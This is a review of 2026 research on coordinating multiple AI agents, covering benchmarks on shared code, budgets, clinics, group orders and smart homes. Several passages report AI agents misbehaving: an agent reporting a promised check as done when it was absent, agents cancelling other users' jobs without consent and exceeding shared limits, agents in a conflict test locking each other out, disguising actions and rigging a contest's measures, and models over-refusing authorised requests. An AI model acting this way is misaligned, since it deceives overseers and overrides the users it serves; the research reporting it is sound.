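The tasks had three levels. In first-level tasks, such as finding a maximum, each agent can reduce its data to one result, and one agent can combine the results. In second-level tasks, such as computing running totals, agents mainly need results from their neighbours. In third-level tasks, such as sorting a list, any agent's data may affect any part of the answer.

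Over 1,620 runs, an average of 36.9% of agents answered correctly with DeepSeek-V3.1, 16.9% with GPT-OSS-120B and 8.2% with Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B. All three are open models, and newer models have overtaken them. Liu and colleagues tested no closed models. The table compares teams of GPT-OSS-120B agents with one agent that had all the data.

| Agents sharing the data | Combining results: one agent / team | Using neighbours' results: one agent / team | Using everyone's data: one agent / team |
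|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.7% / 82.0% | 90.0% / 62.0% | 80.0% / 41.0% |
| 10 | 76.7% / 51.3% | 73.3% / 22.0% | 60.0% / 9.0% |
| 50 | 33.3% / 18.0% | 30.0% / 6.0% | 26.7% / 0.0% |

The amount of data grew with the number of agents, so the single agent's scores also fall from the top of the table to the bottom. In each row, the team and the single agent had the same data, and the team always did worse. By the data processing inequality, a team can't have more information than an agent with all the data, but these teams fell far below that limit.

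The agents usually found a sensible way to communicate. When the task was to find a maximum, for example, nearly all of them sent their results to one agent. Liu and colleagues looked for the causes of failure in about 300 runs and found three, which often occurred together:

- In 37.2% of the runs, an agent answered before it had heard from enough of the others. One agent in a group of 100 had contacted only 28 agents when it gave its answer, which was 208 instead of 114.
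- In 29.9%, the agents gave different answers. In one run, 100 agents gave 12 different answers to the same calculation.
- In 28.6%, an agent had all the data but made a mistake in the calculation, such as answering 619 instead of 620.

A designer can detect the first two by counting how many agents' data an answer uses and by comparing the answers. Agents checked their work in over 95% of runs, whether or not the runs succeeded, so the presence of checking is not a sign of success. Appointing one agent to collect everything doesn't always help either. On the hardest tasks, teams in which one agent took on this role did worse because it had too much data to process. Liu and colleagues propose that agents confirm they have enough information before answering, but they didn't test this.

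Simulated robots have similar trouble. In *CoCoBench* (2026), their average success rate fell from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four. Exchanging messages helped, but it made up for only part of what the teams lost by not having one controller that saw everything.

### Deciding whom to believe

An agent that hears a new fact has to decide whether to believe it. In August 2026, Anthropic published two tests of this. The first was a hidden-profile test in which groups of four agents chose between two options in scenarios such as hiring or buying property. Over 400 episodes per model, the majority chose correctly about 85% of the time with Claude Mythos 5 and 17% to 36% of the time with the other Claude models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Most of the groups did worse than the 50% expected by chance because the shared facts misled them. Anthropic compares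 this with human groups, whose members either never mention their private facts or don't press them once the others agree.

In the second test, one agent had to make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent that a source might be unreliable. The scouts' reports partly overlapped, so the liar would eventually contradict the others. When the scout lied more often, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

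More suspicion would help an agent in the second test but hurt it in the first. In both tests, one source may disagree with all the others, but that source may hold the decisive fact in the first test and be lying in the second. Suppose an agent follows a lone dissenter with probability *q*. It is right with probability *q* when the dissenter is honest and 1 − *q* when the dissenter is lying. If both cases are equally common, the agent is right half the time whatever *q* is, so more suspicion would not reduce its total number of mistakes.

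To do better, the agent has to tell a lying scout from an agent with a private fact in a hidden profile. It can check whether a report conflicts with other evidence, rather than whether the others agree with it. A lying scout contradicts what others report about the same route, while a private fact fits all the others' facts and contradicts only their conclusion. Mythos 5 did well on both tests, so a model can get better at one without getting worse at the other. Anthropic also suggests giving agents something like the reputations, courts and peer review that people use to check each other, but it didn't test these.

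Groups can also know which member is the expert and still not follow that member's judgment. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) asked teams of four agents to rank 15 items by usefulness after a yacht fire or a crash on the moon. One agent in each team received expert information about the items. After four rounds of discussion, the teams' rankings of the yacht items had 55.6% more error than the expert's, and 58.6% more when the researchers told the team which agent was the expert. These teams used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, both long outdated.

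The transcripts show the agents compromising. In the moon task, an expert refused to move a portable heater up the list because the spacesuits already controlled temperature. Another agent then proposed moving it up anyway, as a compromise. Teams that compromised more made larger errors on two of the three tasks of this kind, and teams that deferred to the expert made smaller ones.

Larger teams did worse relative to their expert, as one would expect if agents roughly average their opinions. If an expert ranks an item 13th and everyone else ranks it 5th, the average is 7th in a team of four and 6th in a team of eight. Averaging also limits the damage a bad member can do. When the researchers told one agent to sabotage the ranking, the results were only slightly worse.

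Pappu and colleagues also tested teams of different models on 100 questions from each of five exams. They report that the teams scored 6.3% to 41.1% below an ideal "best member" that picks the right agent separately for each question. The table also includes the best single model, which a designer could actually use instead of the team.

| Exam | Best single model | Team | Team told who is best on each question | At least one member right |
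|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79.0% |

The ordinary teams scored slightly below the best single model on four exams and well below it on MATH-500. With a hint about whom to trust on each question, the teams beat that model on four of the five exams. So they could make some use of expertise on these exams, although nobody could supply such a hint for every question outside an experiment.

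### Promises about shared code

Agents that have agreed on a plan still have to carry it out. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 652 programming tasks. In each, two agents add different features to the same program, working on separate copies of the code and exchanging messages. The features are compatible but usually involve changes to the same parts of the code. A pair succeeds only if their changes can be merged and the result passes the tests for both features.

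Across five models, pairs of agents had success rates about 30% lower on average than one agent that built both features. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of tasks in pairs, roughly half as often as alone. Lack of computation doesn't explain the gap, since each agent could take up to 100 actions, so a pair could take twice as many as a single agent.

The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. The messages reduced conflicts between their edits, but pairs that could exchange messages succeeded no more often than pairs that couldn't. In one failed task, the agents agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed the values their code would use. Their edits merged smoothly, but the program didn't work.

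Khatua and colleagues read the records of 50 failures and assigned each a main cause:

- **Expectations (42%).** An agent described its plan clearly, but its partner worked as if that code wouldn't exist.
- **Commitments (32%).** An agent didn't do what it had promised. One promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it was done, but the merged code didn't contain it.
- **Communication (26%).** Agents failed to pass on what mattered. For example, one asked its partner which of two approaches it preferred and got no answer, so both carried on with their own assumptions.

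The broken promise was hard to catch because the partner agent couldn't see the other agent's copy of the code. Signs of trouble during the work include repeated status updates, unanswered questions, and claims of finished work with no code to support them. Many questions relative to planning messages can also be a bad sign. Agents that avoided conflicts sent about two planning messages for every question, compared with 1.3 for those that didn't.

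Conflicts occurred in 29.4% of runs that opened with a plan and 51.5% of those that didn't. Agents in successful pairs made specific plans, in which they named exact line ranges, confirmed who would do what, or offered each other complete alternatives to choose from. These are correlations, however, and rewording the agents' instructions helped only slightly.

### Making promises easy to check

If agents fail because they can't check each other's work, letting them see it should help. CooperBench's *team harness ablation report* tested this on 50 of the benchmark's tasks. A single agent completed 24. Pairs that could only send messages completed 13, and pairs that could also exchange code through a shared repository completed 28.

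On the full set, the advantage over a single agent disappeared. A May 2026 report from the same project, CooperBench (2026), gives these results for GPT-5.5:

| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents with a shared repository | 51% | 3 min 26 s |
| One agent | 56% | 3 min 50 s |
| Lead agent and member, with a shared task list and notes | 61% | 4 min 23 s |

Seeing each other's code led some agents to copy each other's work until only one of the two features was left. As a result, both agents submitted identical code in 32% of the pairs with a shared repository.

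The team with a lead agent avoided this because the lead had to combine the two features and test the result. In a test on 50 tasks, the team completed 31 with its shared notes and task list, 20 without the task list and 15 without the notes. Adding rules for reporting progress made no clear difference, and the lead spent time reminding its partner to mark items as done. The lead was also a weak point. When this team failed, the combined code usually didn't run at all.

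The 61% shows that the right structure can turn the disadvantage of working together into a modest advantage. The developers didn't record token use, however, so it's unclear whether the team would beat a single agent with the same compute budget.

Another remedy is to have software enforce what the agents agree on. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents that keep having the same trouble can propose a rule, such as requiring a review and up-to-date tests for changes to a shared interface. Once the group adopts the rule, the software assigns the reviewer and can refuse a change that breaks the rule. The rule stays in force when new agents replace those that wrote it.

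Du and colleagues tested this with new agents on ten software projects. The finished projects scored 25.4% for correct behaviour when the agents inherited no rules, 34.6% when they could read inherited rules, and 41.2% when software also enforced those rules. In a larger comparison, letting teams make and enforce rules raised the share of requirements they fully met from 14.1% to 19.8%. Those teams also used about 70% more tokens, which may account for some of the gain.

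Relic completed 371 of 469 *CooperBench* tasks, or 79.1%. Du and colleagues had left out the other 183 as broken, so this score isn't comparable with those above. The broken tasks also suggest that the original scores understate what agents can do, alone or in pairs. In a direct comparison on 47 tasks with one model, Relic completed 28 and a single agent 26, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

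### A limit that belongs to the whole team

Some agreements can fail even if every agent's actions look reasonable. Suppose two agents share a budget of ten test runs and each decides to use six. Each decision is within the limit, but together they use twelve. In *Global Coherence*, Heng (2026) proves that agents who check only their own use can't guarantee that they will stay within a shared budget.

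Heng tested this with tasks from *TeamBench* (2026), in which a planner sees the full requirements, an executor changes the files and a verifier checks the result. On one task, the whole team could run 20 commands. Each arrangement had five runs, all with the model gpt-6-sol:

- Ordinary teams exceeded the limit in all five runs, using 57 to 72 commands.
- When the agents could see the running total, the median fell from 70 commands to 29, but four of the five runs still exceeded the limit.
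- When software kept the total and refused the 21st command, every run stopped at exactly 20.
- When the executor had its own quota of 14 and the verifier one of 6, no run exceeded the limit.

Showing the total reduced how far the agents exceeded the limit but didn't keep them within it. Two agents using the last few commands at the same moment might explain a total of 21 or 22, but is unlikely to explain 29, so the agents probably carried on after they could see they had passed the limit. The enforced limits didn't reduce average progress on the task. Quotas are simpler than a central count, but one agent can't use another's unused commands.

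To enforce a limit, the software also has to count the right thing. In an earlier trial, it counted something other than the commands the limit applied to, so enforcement made no difference and teams ran between 22 and 67 commands. All these trials are small, but the difference between five violations in five runs and none in five is unlikely to be due to chance.

An agent can also keep a promise and have the result undone later. In another of Heng's experiments, agents handled simulated telephone support, and the software reversed a change an agent had made without notifying it. Agents with ordinary checks on their actions nearly always treated the job as finished and scored 0.07 out of 1. When a monitor sent them a single notice that the change no longer held, they redid the change in all 15 trials and scored 1.

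### Larger groups and newer models

Anthropic tested how well larger groups share work by having 10 to 80 agents build a fantasy game together for 12 hours. Each agent had its own virtual computer, and the group shared a forum and a code repository. Some groups chose their own teams, some had set roles, and some had one agent as chief executive, but these instructions made little difference. Copies of one model again showed correlated behaviour in an early version, where 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave their separate lines of work the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

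Anthropic measured how many of the proposed changes the groups merged into the game, and how much the agents worked on each other's files. An agent that wrote a quarter of a file, for example, has a code-sharing score of 0.75 for that file. The results differed between generations of Claude:

- Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents worked on the same files but merged few of their changes. With 80 agents, they proposed 876 and 980 changes, which often conflicted, and then abandoned most of them.
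- Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, but mainly because each kept to its own files.
- Sonnet 5 agents worked on shared files and still merged most of their changes.

Sonnet 5 agents therefore merged their changes smoothly, which the other models' agents could do only by avoiding each other. All the models still produced poor games, with confusing controls and a pace too fast or too slow for people, so merging changes smoothly isn't enough to make a good product.

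Agents also show signs of progress outside software. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only limited hints. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), coding agents scored up to 21.93 out of 25 when playing with copies of themselves, compared with 17.5 and 13.33 for earlier methods based on language models. Specialised game-playing systems still scored higher with copies of themselves, but the coding agents outscored them when paired with an unfamiliar program.

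## Coordinating agents that act for different people

In most of the experiments so far, the agents worked towards the same goal. But people also send agents to deal with other people's agents over things they share, such as a budget, a calendar or a restaurant bill. *MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol for such agents, uses "principal" to mean the person or organisation an agent answers to. Agents with the same principal can refer any conflict to that principal, but when they have different principals, no one has authority over all the agents, so there may be nobody to settle the conflict.

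Sharing information also becomes harder. Pynadath and Tambe argued that free communication can turn a team into a single decision-maker. This works only if the members have the same goal. An agent that exaggerates how busy its user is may get that user a better meeting time and leave everyone else with a worse one. Even an honest agent has good reason not to reveal its user's whole calendar.

An agent also has to stay loyal to its user while it talks to someone else. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) gives the example of agents that call companies to negotiate a customer's bill. Such an agent has to be helpful enough to reach a deal without revealing more than its user would want. The person on the other end may flatter it, pressure it or invent a deadline.

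### One coordinator or an agent for each user

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested what happens when each user has a separate agent. They built 77 scenarios in which several users' requests compete for one resource, and compared three arrangements:

- a coordinator, which receives every user's request
- a silent team, in which each user has an agent but the agents can't message each other
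- a peer-to-peer team, in which each user has an agent and the agents can exchange messages

They ran most scenarios 20 times with each arrangement and used up to five models. Each request was easy enough for one agent to handle, so the differences should mostly come from coordination. The table shows average scores for two of the models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

| What the users share | What the score measures | Coordinator: Opus 5 / Sonnet 5 | Peer-to-peer team: Opus 5 / Sonnet 5 |
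|---|---|---|---|
| A token budget | Value of finished jobs, compared with the best plan | 64% / 32% | 30% / 12% |
| A software release queue | Value of changes released, compared with the best plan | 92% / 93% | 81% / 78% |
| A clinic's calendar | Urgent patients booked in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84% / 74% | 71% / 65% |
| A group order or booking | How often the group honours one user's special request | 88% / 75% | 44% / 37% |

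The coordinator did better in all four settings, and extra computation doesn't explain the difference. Paliskara and colleagues plan to release 74 of the scenarios as a benchmark called MAMUBench. Running all 74 once under every arrangement took about 5.4 billion tokens, of which peer-to-peer teams of Opus 5 used 3.4 billion.

### A budget that nobody manages

In one of the 25 budget scenarios, four researchers have 92 jobs that start automatically overnight. The jobs need 288 million tokens, but the shared budget is 100 million. Nadia's 40 jobs provide evidence for a decision about a product launch on Monday. Viktor's ten are for a research paper, Omar's 40 are routine checks, and Rosa's two are for an experiment that she says can wait. The agents never see the values used for scoring, so they must infer from remarks like these which jobs matter most.

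If no agent steps in, the jobs together use about 320,000 tokens a minute, and the budget runs out after a little over five hours. Nadia's, Viktor's and Omar's jobs each take 15 hours, so none of them finishes. Splitting the budget equally also wastes tokens. With 25 million tokens each, Nadia and Omar could finish 13 jobs and Viktor four. Rosa's two jobs need 90 million tokens in total, so if they are the same size, she would use up her share without finishing either.

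A good plan therefore has to stop many jobs early. In a peer-to-peer team, no particular agent is responsible for doing this, and as teams grew, a smaller share of agents took any action. Between teams of four and teams of sixteen, that share fell from 66% to 10% for Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol. Larger teams also scored lower, and lower scores were associated with low participation, late starts and especially tokens used on jobs that never finished. Silent teams did worst, reaching 7% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5.

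Some agents went to the opposite extreme and stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent. Agents using GPT or Qwen models did this between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, Sonnet 5 agents did it 0.59 times, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so a group can score well while treating some users in ways they would object to.

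The remedy that worked here was a lead agent with no jobs of its own. In some tests only the lead could change jobs, and in others it just gave advice. Both kinds of lead improved the score at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. When the researchers also told the lead to rank jobs strictly by value for the resources they used, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator, but the largest teams did not.

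However, the comparison is biased towards the lead, which was told to use tokens where they would do the most good and not to aim for equal shares. The coordinator was told only to do its best for everyone, and might also have done better with the lead's instructions.

### A lead without a decision to enforce

The release queue shows that appointing a lead isn't enough. In the hardest of its three scenarios, four users each want a change to a software library released within 105 minutes. Testing all four changes takes 130 minutes on the only test machine, so one has to wait. The best one to delay is the correction to the documentation's examples, since the others include a security fix and a repair that two customers are waiting for.

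Across all three scenarios, the coordinator handled 97% to 100% of pairs of changes in order of value, compared with 19% to 49% for peer-to-peer teams. Paliskara and colleagues tried several remedies. The table shows results for the hardest scenario as a share of the best possible value.

| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 79% | 79% |
| Peer-to-peer team | 65% | 55% |
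| Team with a lead but no guidance | 38% | 44% |
| Team told the order of priority, no lead | 97% | 67% |
| Team told the order and to drop the last change, no lead | 83% | 95% |
| Team and lead told the order | 45% | 67% |
| Team and lead told the order, with the lead told to drop the last change | 95% | 96% |

The results for teams that knew the order come from only four or five runs each, so small differences mean little. But having a lead clearly didn't help by itself. Teams did well once someone had decided which changes mattered most, and usually also which one to leave out. A release manager with authority over all four changes made that decision, and agents acting for separate companies wouldn't have such a manager.

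### Facts in the wrong hands at a clinic

In the clinic scenarios, patients phone a clinic that has no free appointments. Each caller has a separate agent, so a team has 17 to 52 agents. To fit in an urgent patient, an agent has to free up a routine appointment, then rebook the patient who had it.

One caller, Dennis Ashfold, takes the blood thinner warfarin and has just started an antibiotic that can interfere with it. His clinic's rules require a blood test the same day. In one version of the scenario, he explains all this himself. In the other, he calls only to move next week's test, and his daughter mentions the antibiotic to another agent while asking about her inhaler. In that version, the agents have to combine what they have heard to see the danger, like the groups in a hidden-profile test.

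Splitting up the facts hurt some teams badly. The success rate of GPT-5.6-sol teams fell from 92.8% to 56.9%, while the rate for a coordinator using the same model fell only from 96.8% to 92.6%. Opus 5 teams did about equally well in both versions, at 71.1% and 70.2%. Their main problem was failing to act. In 80% of the cases where they missed a patient whose facts had been split up, at least one agent knew all the facts by the end of the run. The agents often booked the patient on a later day rather than move a routine appointment. Sonnet 5 agents more often offered an alternative, such as a place on the waiting list or advice on self-care.

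More messages didn't solve this. On the runs that both kinds of team completed, silent teams of Opus 5 succeeded 81.0% of the time and peer-to-peer teams 69.5%. The silent teams could still pass on some of the information by reading and writing shared patient notes.

Clearer booking instructions did help. Paliskara and colleagues told the agents not to put off an urgent patient with an alternative, to act on facts they heard from relatives, and to book before ending the call. The success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 teams and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5 teams.

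Both figures are higher than the coordinators' 84.3% and 74.2%, but the coordinators didn't get the new instructions. The researchers had also selected scenarios that a Sonnet 5 coordinator could handle 80% of the time, which may have favoured coordinators in the original comparison. The clinic results therefore show that separate agents can do this job well, but they don't show which arrangement is better when both have good instructions.

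### Ordering before reading the messages

In the group-order scenarios, 4 to 16 people each have an assistant, and the assistants share a food order or a trip booking. One person has a special request that affects the others. In one scenario, four colleagues have $92 for dinner. Darius, who can't eat gluten, has left a note asking for two inexpensive side dishes so that the others can have proper meals. An order that follows his note costs $91.90. If any assistant, including his own, orders him a full gluten-free meal, his colleagues have to give something up.

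Peer-to-peer teams honoured such requests about half as often as coordinators did, and silent teams rarely honoured them. Across four models, the assistant that placed the order had been sent the request in 94% to 99% of completed orders, but the request had entered its context, the text the model could read, in only 47% to 67%. The software delivered messages between an assistant's turns, so an assistant that was still working could place the order while a message was waiting. Groups honoured 56% to 68% of requests that the ordering assistant had seen, and 19% to 36% of those it hadn't.

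Assistants also changed the order in ways that violated the request, such as adding a dish the person had declined. This happened at least once in 65% to 77% of runs, depending on the model. In one run with Sonnet 5, the assistants made 519 such changes. In 58% of Opus 5 runs and 53% of Sonnet 5 runs, an assistant made a claim about a person that its information didn't support. Opus 5 itself identified these claims, and the researchers didn't check its judgments against those of people. They also couldn't tell whether the order changes or the unsupported claims caused groups to fail.

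To test remedies, Paliskara and colleagues reran peer-to-peer runs that had failed. The table shows how often the group then honoured the request.

| Change | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead agent may place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| The software blocks the order while its sender has unread messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |

The lead made almost no difference because it didn't deal with the cause of the failures. Even without a lead, only the assistant that had opened the order could place it. Appointing a lead changed which assistant could place the order, but the lead could still order before reading its messages. The lead in the budget scenarios had a much larger role because it worked out how to divide the whole budget.

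Written rules helped less reliably than the block. With house rules against ordering too early and changing other people's items, Opus 5 teams honoured 58% of requests, up from 44%, and Sonnet 5 teams honoured 61%, up from 37%. But when an assistant overrode a request by changing another user's items, over 90% of the time it still did so before that user's assistant had sent any message.

### Agents with incompatible instructions

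The users in these scenarios could all have accepted a reasonable compromise. Anthropic tested what happens when the agents' instructions can't all be carried out. Three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program on a shared computer, but each in a different programming language. At first, none of them knew about the others. Anthropic ran the test 120 times per model, for four hours each time, and sorted the results into four outcomes:

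- **Force:** one agent locked the others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one agent gave up.
- **Truce:** all the agents agreed on how to end the conflict.
- **Unresolved:** the conflict was still going on at the end.

The agents quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They undid each other's work, blocked each other's access and disguised some of their actions. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or stayed unresolved. Most runs with the newer Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 reached an outcome within two hours, and 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

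The 98% figure makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was, because in some of its runs one agent locked the others out before relenting and agreeing to a truce. Anthropic concludes that more capable models aren't necessarily better at coordinating and can use force sooner. All three agents in each run used the same model, so the test doesn't show how Mythos 5 would deal with a less cooperative model.

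A truce may not serve the users well either. Often the agents removed their harmful code, explained the conflict and asked a person to step in, which is probably what the users would have wanted. But in several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which programming language performed best. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that seemed neutral but were likely to favour Rust. It won, and the others gave up what their users had asked for, though none of the users had agreed to settle the matter by a contest.

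A coordinator would have received all three instructions at the start and could have asked which one to follow. It couldn't have satisfied all three users, but it would have revealed the contradiction before any agent did damage.

### The case against one agent for everyone

These experiments seem to support giving everyone's requests to one coordinator, but that is only possible if everyone accepts the coordinator. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems in which several organisations agree on common rules, and open environments with no central authority. A research group or a clinic can appoint a coordinator for its own staff. Rival companies would have to agree on one, and agents that meet on the open internet may have no one to appoint one.

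A coordinator also needs a way to weigh its users' interests against each other. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, describe its task as choosing the action *a* that maximises

∑ *wᵢUᵢ*(*a*),

where *Uᵢ*(*a*) is how good the action is for user *i* and *wᵢ* is the weight given to that user. The coordinator must also obey rules about whose instructions take priority and who may see what. Suppose a budget can pay for a job worth 6 to Ana or a job worth 4 to Ben. With equal weights, Ana's job wins by 6 to 4. If Ben's weight is twice Ana's, his job wins by 8 to 6. More intelligence can help a coordinator estimate the 6 and the 4, but someone has to choose the weights.

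Paliskara and colleagues chose the priorities when they assigned values to the jobs in the budget scenarios. The coordinator, at 64%, served those priorities better than a team did, but not every user was necessarily better off. Someone whose jobs it dropped might have preferred a separate agent.

Even when the rules are clear, current models don't always follow them. Yang and colleagues tested 26 models as agents that serve several users at once. In one test, a model received requests from people with different levels of authority. When the requests conflicted, GPT-5.6-sol's accuracy in carrying out the right ones fell from 94.2% to 86.8%, and Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 86% to 62%. In a variant, the prompt gave junior employees the highest authority because they owned the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy then fell by 6.7 percentage points, which suggests that it relied partly on job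 titles. Three other models showed no measurable drop.

Another test put the model in charge of confidential information, such as a salary database that only the head of human resources may see. Other users tried to get at it, sometimes by claiming permission they didn't have. Models that protected the information well often refused legitimate requests:

| Model | Score for protecting information | Score for helping authorised users |
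|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |

Protection also weakened during long conversations. Sonnet 5's score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth, so a model that passes a single test may still leak information later. GLM-5.3's scores show that a model can do fairly well on both measures.

When Yang and colleagues reran conversations with only one user speaking at a time, all four models they tested served authorised users better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also protected information better, but the other three protected it less well. GPT-5.2's protection score fell from 100 to 68.1, perhaps because the authorised users' messages had been reminding it of the rules.

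Scheduling a meeting was the hardest test. The best model, GLM-5.3, succeeded 80.1% of the time. The success rates of four other models were 15 to 32 percentage points higher when one organiser answered for all the participants. The participants' calendars and requirements were the same in both cases, so much of the difficulty came from keeping track of several people. A coordinator avoids the problem of agents failing to talk to each other, but it still has to avoid confusing one user with another.

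A coordinator's mistakes can also do more damage because it may hold everyone's private information. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) are more worried about deliberate misuse by its owner. They distinguish a representative, such as a lawyer, who acts for one side from a go-between who deals with both. A large internet company that provides the go-between could use what it learns to steer people's choices, favour its own products and make it hard for users to leave. They argue that each user should instead control their own agent, preferably running on their own device or in an encrypted private cloud.

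Their argument concerns who controls the agent more than how many people it serves. A clinic's coordinator that answers to the clinic and its patients would raise less concern than one owned by a company selling medicines. Separate representatives still have to coordinate, and results from Paliskara and colleagues show how serious a drawback that can be. Kapoor and colleagues accept that representatives would need some service to match people with each other, but think the representatives could watch it for abuse and switch to a better one.

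### Sharing costs without sharing calendars

Agents may be able to work together without telling a coordinator everything. *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested how much agents need to reveal to arrange meetings. In each of 90 tasks, five agents with separate private calendars had to arrange five meetings, each for three people. The calendars were mostly full, so someone usually had to move something already scheduled. In half of the tasks, moving some errands carried a higher penalty than moving others.

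Two meeting times can both be possible but disrupt people's plans to very different degrees. Suppose a meeting at ten would make one person cancel a hospital appointment, while a meeting at two would make two people each postpone a trip to the shops. Assistants that share only how many people have to move something would choose ten, even though it causes the more serious disruption.

The seven models arranged 77% to 84% of the meetings in the tasks with varied costs. GPT-5.4 Mini revealed little about its users' calendars, but its meetings caused the most unnecessary disruption and spread it the least fairly. It offered times about as often as other models, but mentioned its user's costs or constraints in only 6.3% of the messages that Zou and colleagues examined, compared with 29.2% for the others. Agents were instructed not to share exact costs, but they were allowed to say roughly how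 difficult a change would be. Llama 4 Maverick revealed even less about its users' calendars and caused the least disruption. Agents can therefore protect privacy without producing unfair results, as long as they share the information needed for the decision.

Zou and colleagues also ran four fixed procedures as ordinary software, and two of them arranged more meetings than the language models did. In one of these, each participant's program sends the meeting's organiser a number for every time slot, showing how disruptive that slot would be. The organiser picks the slot with the lowest total. This procedure arranged every meeting, using two messages for each and causing little unnecessary disruption. The two procedures that revealed least arranged fewer meetings than the language models. In one of them, programs revealed little about the calendars beyond whether they could accept a proposed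 time. It arranged only 63% of the meetings in the tasks with varied levels of disruption and caused about eleven times as much unnecessary disruption as the first procedure.

In the first procedure, the organiser coordinates one decision at a time. The organiser learns how inconvenient each slot is for the others, but not what they are doing or why. The procedure depends on honest reports, because a program that overstates its user's inconvenience can shift the burden onto someone else. Zou and colleagues assumed that all the agents reported truthfully.

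## Running several agents in one home

Most homes with smart devices don't need several agents. Lamps, locks and temperature sensors make no choices, so one agent can read every sensor and send every command, however many devices there are. Household jobs rarely require agents to cooperate, because one program with access to both the heating and the electricity meter could manage both.

The reasons for using several agents are mostly practical. A household that wants help with heating, energy use, security and the care of an elderly resident could use one agent on a hub (the small computer that connects the devices) or a separate agent for each job.

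| | One hub agent | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Every maker has to let the hub control its devices | Each maker can supply its own agent, but perhaps nobody handles conflicts |
| Reach | Covers only the devices that connect to the hub | An agent can run on a phone or device that the hub can't control |
| Failure | One crash can stop all the automation | The others carry on, unless they depend on the agent that failed |
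| Privacy | One agent sees the whole household's data | Each agent can see only what its job needs |

The best division depends on the job. It makes sense to give heating and energy use to one agent, because they affect each other constantly and two agents would both adjust the same heater. Care is the strongest case for a separate agent, since controlling the heating doesn't require anyone's medical records. Security may need its own agent if an outside company monitors the alarm.

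Families also seem to want some separation between agents. In *Families' Vision of Generative AI Agents for Household Safety*, Wen, Liu and Yao (2025) held interviews and design sessions with 13 pairs of parents and teenagers in the United States. The families preferred several agents, such as a household manager, a tutor and a therapist, and wanted each to keep sensitive information from the others. They were imagining future agents, so the study doesn't show whether this arrangement would work.

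### How well one agent runs a home

*SMH-Bench* (2026) tested 13 language models on 1,100 tasks in simulated homes with up to 135 devices. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro (since superseded), completed 85.2% of tasks when it could look up the state of the home as it worked. It completed 94% of simple commands but only 64% of tasks that set up an automation, such as turning on the hall lights whenever a sensor detects movement. Models did worse in larger homes, although the paper's figures for this drop are hard to reconcile with its overall scores. Each model worked alone, so the results don't show whether dividing a large home among several agents would help.

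Letting an agent work in repeated steps of reasoning and acting doesn't always help. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026) found in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* that this added little on commands involving several devices, but was more promising for recovering from failures such as power cuts and lost connections.

### Four agents and a shared record

Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HearthNet*, built a home system with four agents that run continuously, each on its own machine:

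- The lead agent receives the resident's requests, divides them up and settles conflicts.
- The home manager controls lights, speakers and other devices through Home Assistant, a widely used home-automation program.
- The phone manager controls devices that only work through a phone app, by operating the app's screen as a person would.
- The librarian keeps a shared record of what has happened and can't control any device.

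The agents exchange messages over a shared channel, and the librarian copies the important events into Git, software that keeps every version of a file. Each version of the record has its own identifier, so an agent can state which version its plan relies on. An agent that restarts after a crash reads the latest version and continues from there.

A request passes through four steps:

1. The agent that receives the request reads the latest record, including the state of the devices and the rules about who may control them.
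2. The lead agent divides the request into tasks, and the managers propose specific actions.
3. The lead agent checks each proposal against the record and the rules. If it approves, it issues a lease, which is a short-lived permission to operate a device. The lease names the manager, the device, the action, the allowed settings, the version of the record and the time the permission ends.
4. The manager sends the command with its lease. Software that controls the device refuses the command if the lease is missing, expired, too narrow or based on an old version of the record. The librarian then records the result.

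Zhan and colleagues demonstrated the system with real devices. In the first demonstration, a person wrote "I'm working from home today." The lead agent decided to soften the lighting, quiet the speaker and turn off the television. The agents carried this out in four of five runs, typically in eight seconds. In the failed run, the phone manager mistook one app's icon for another's.

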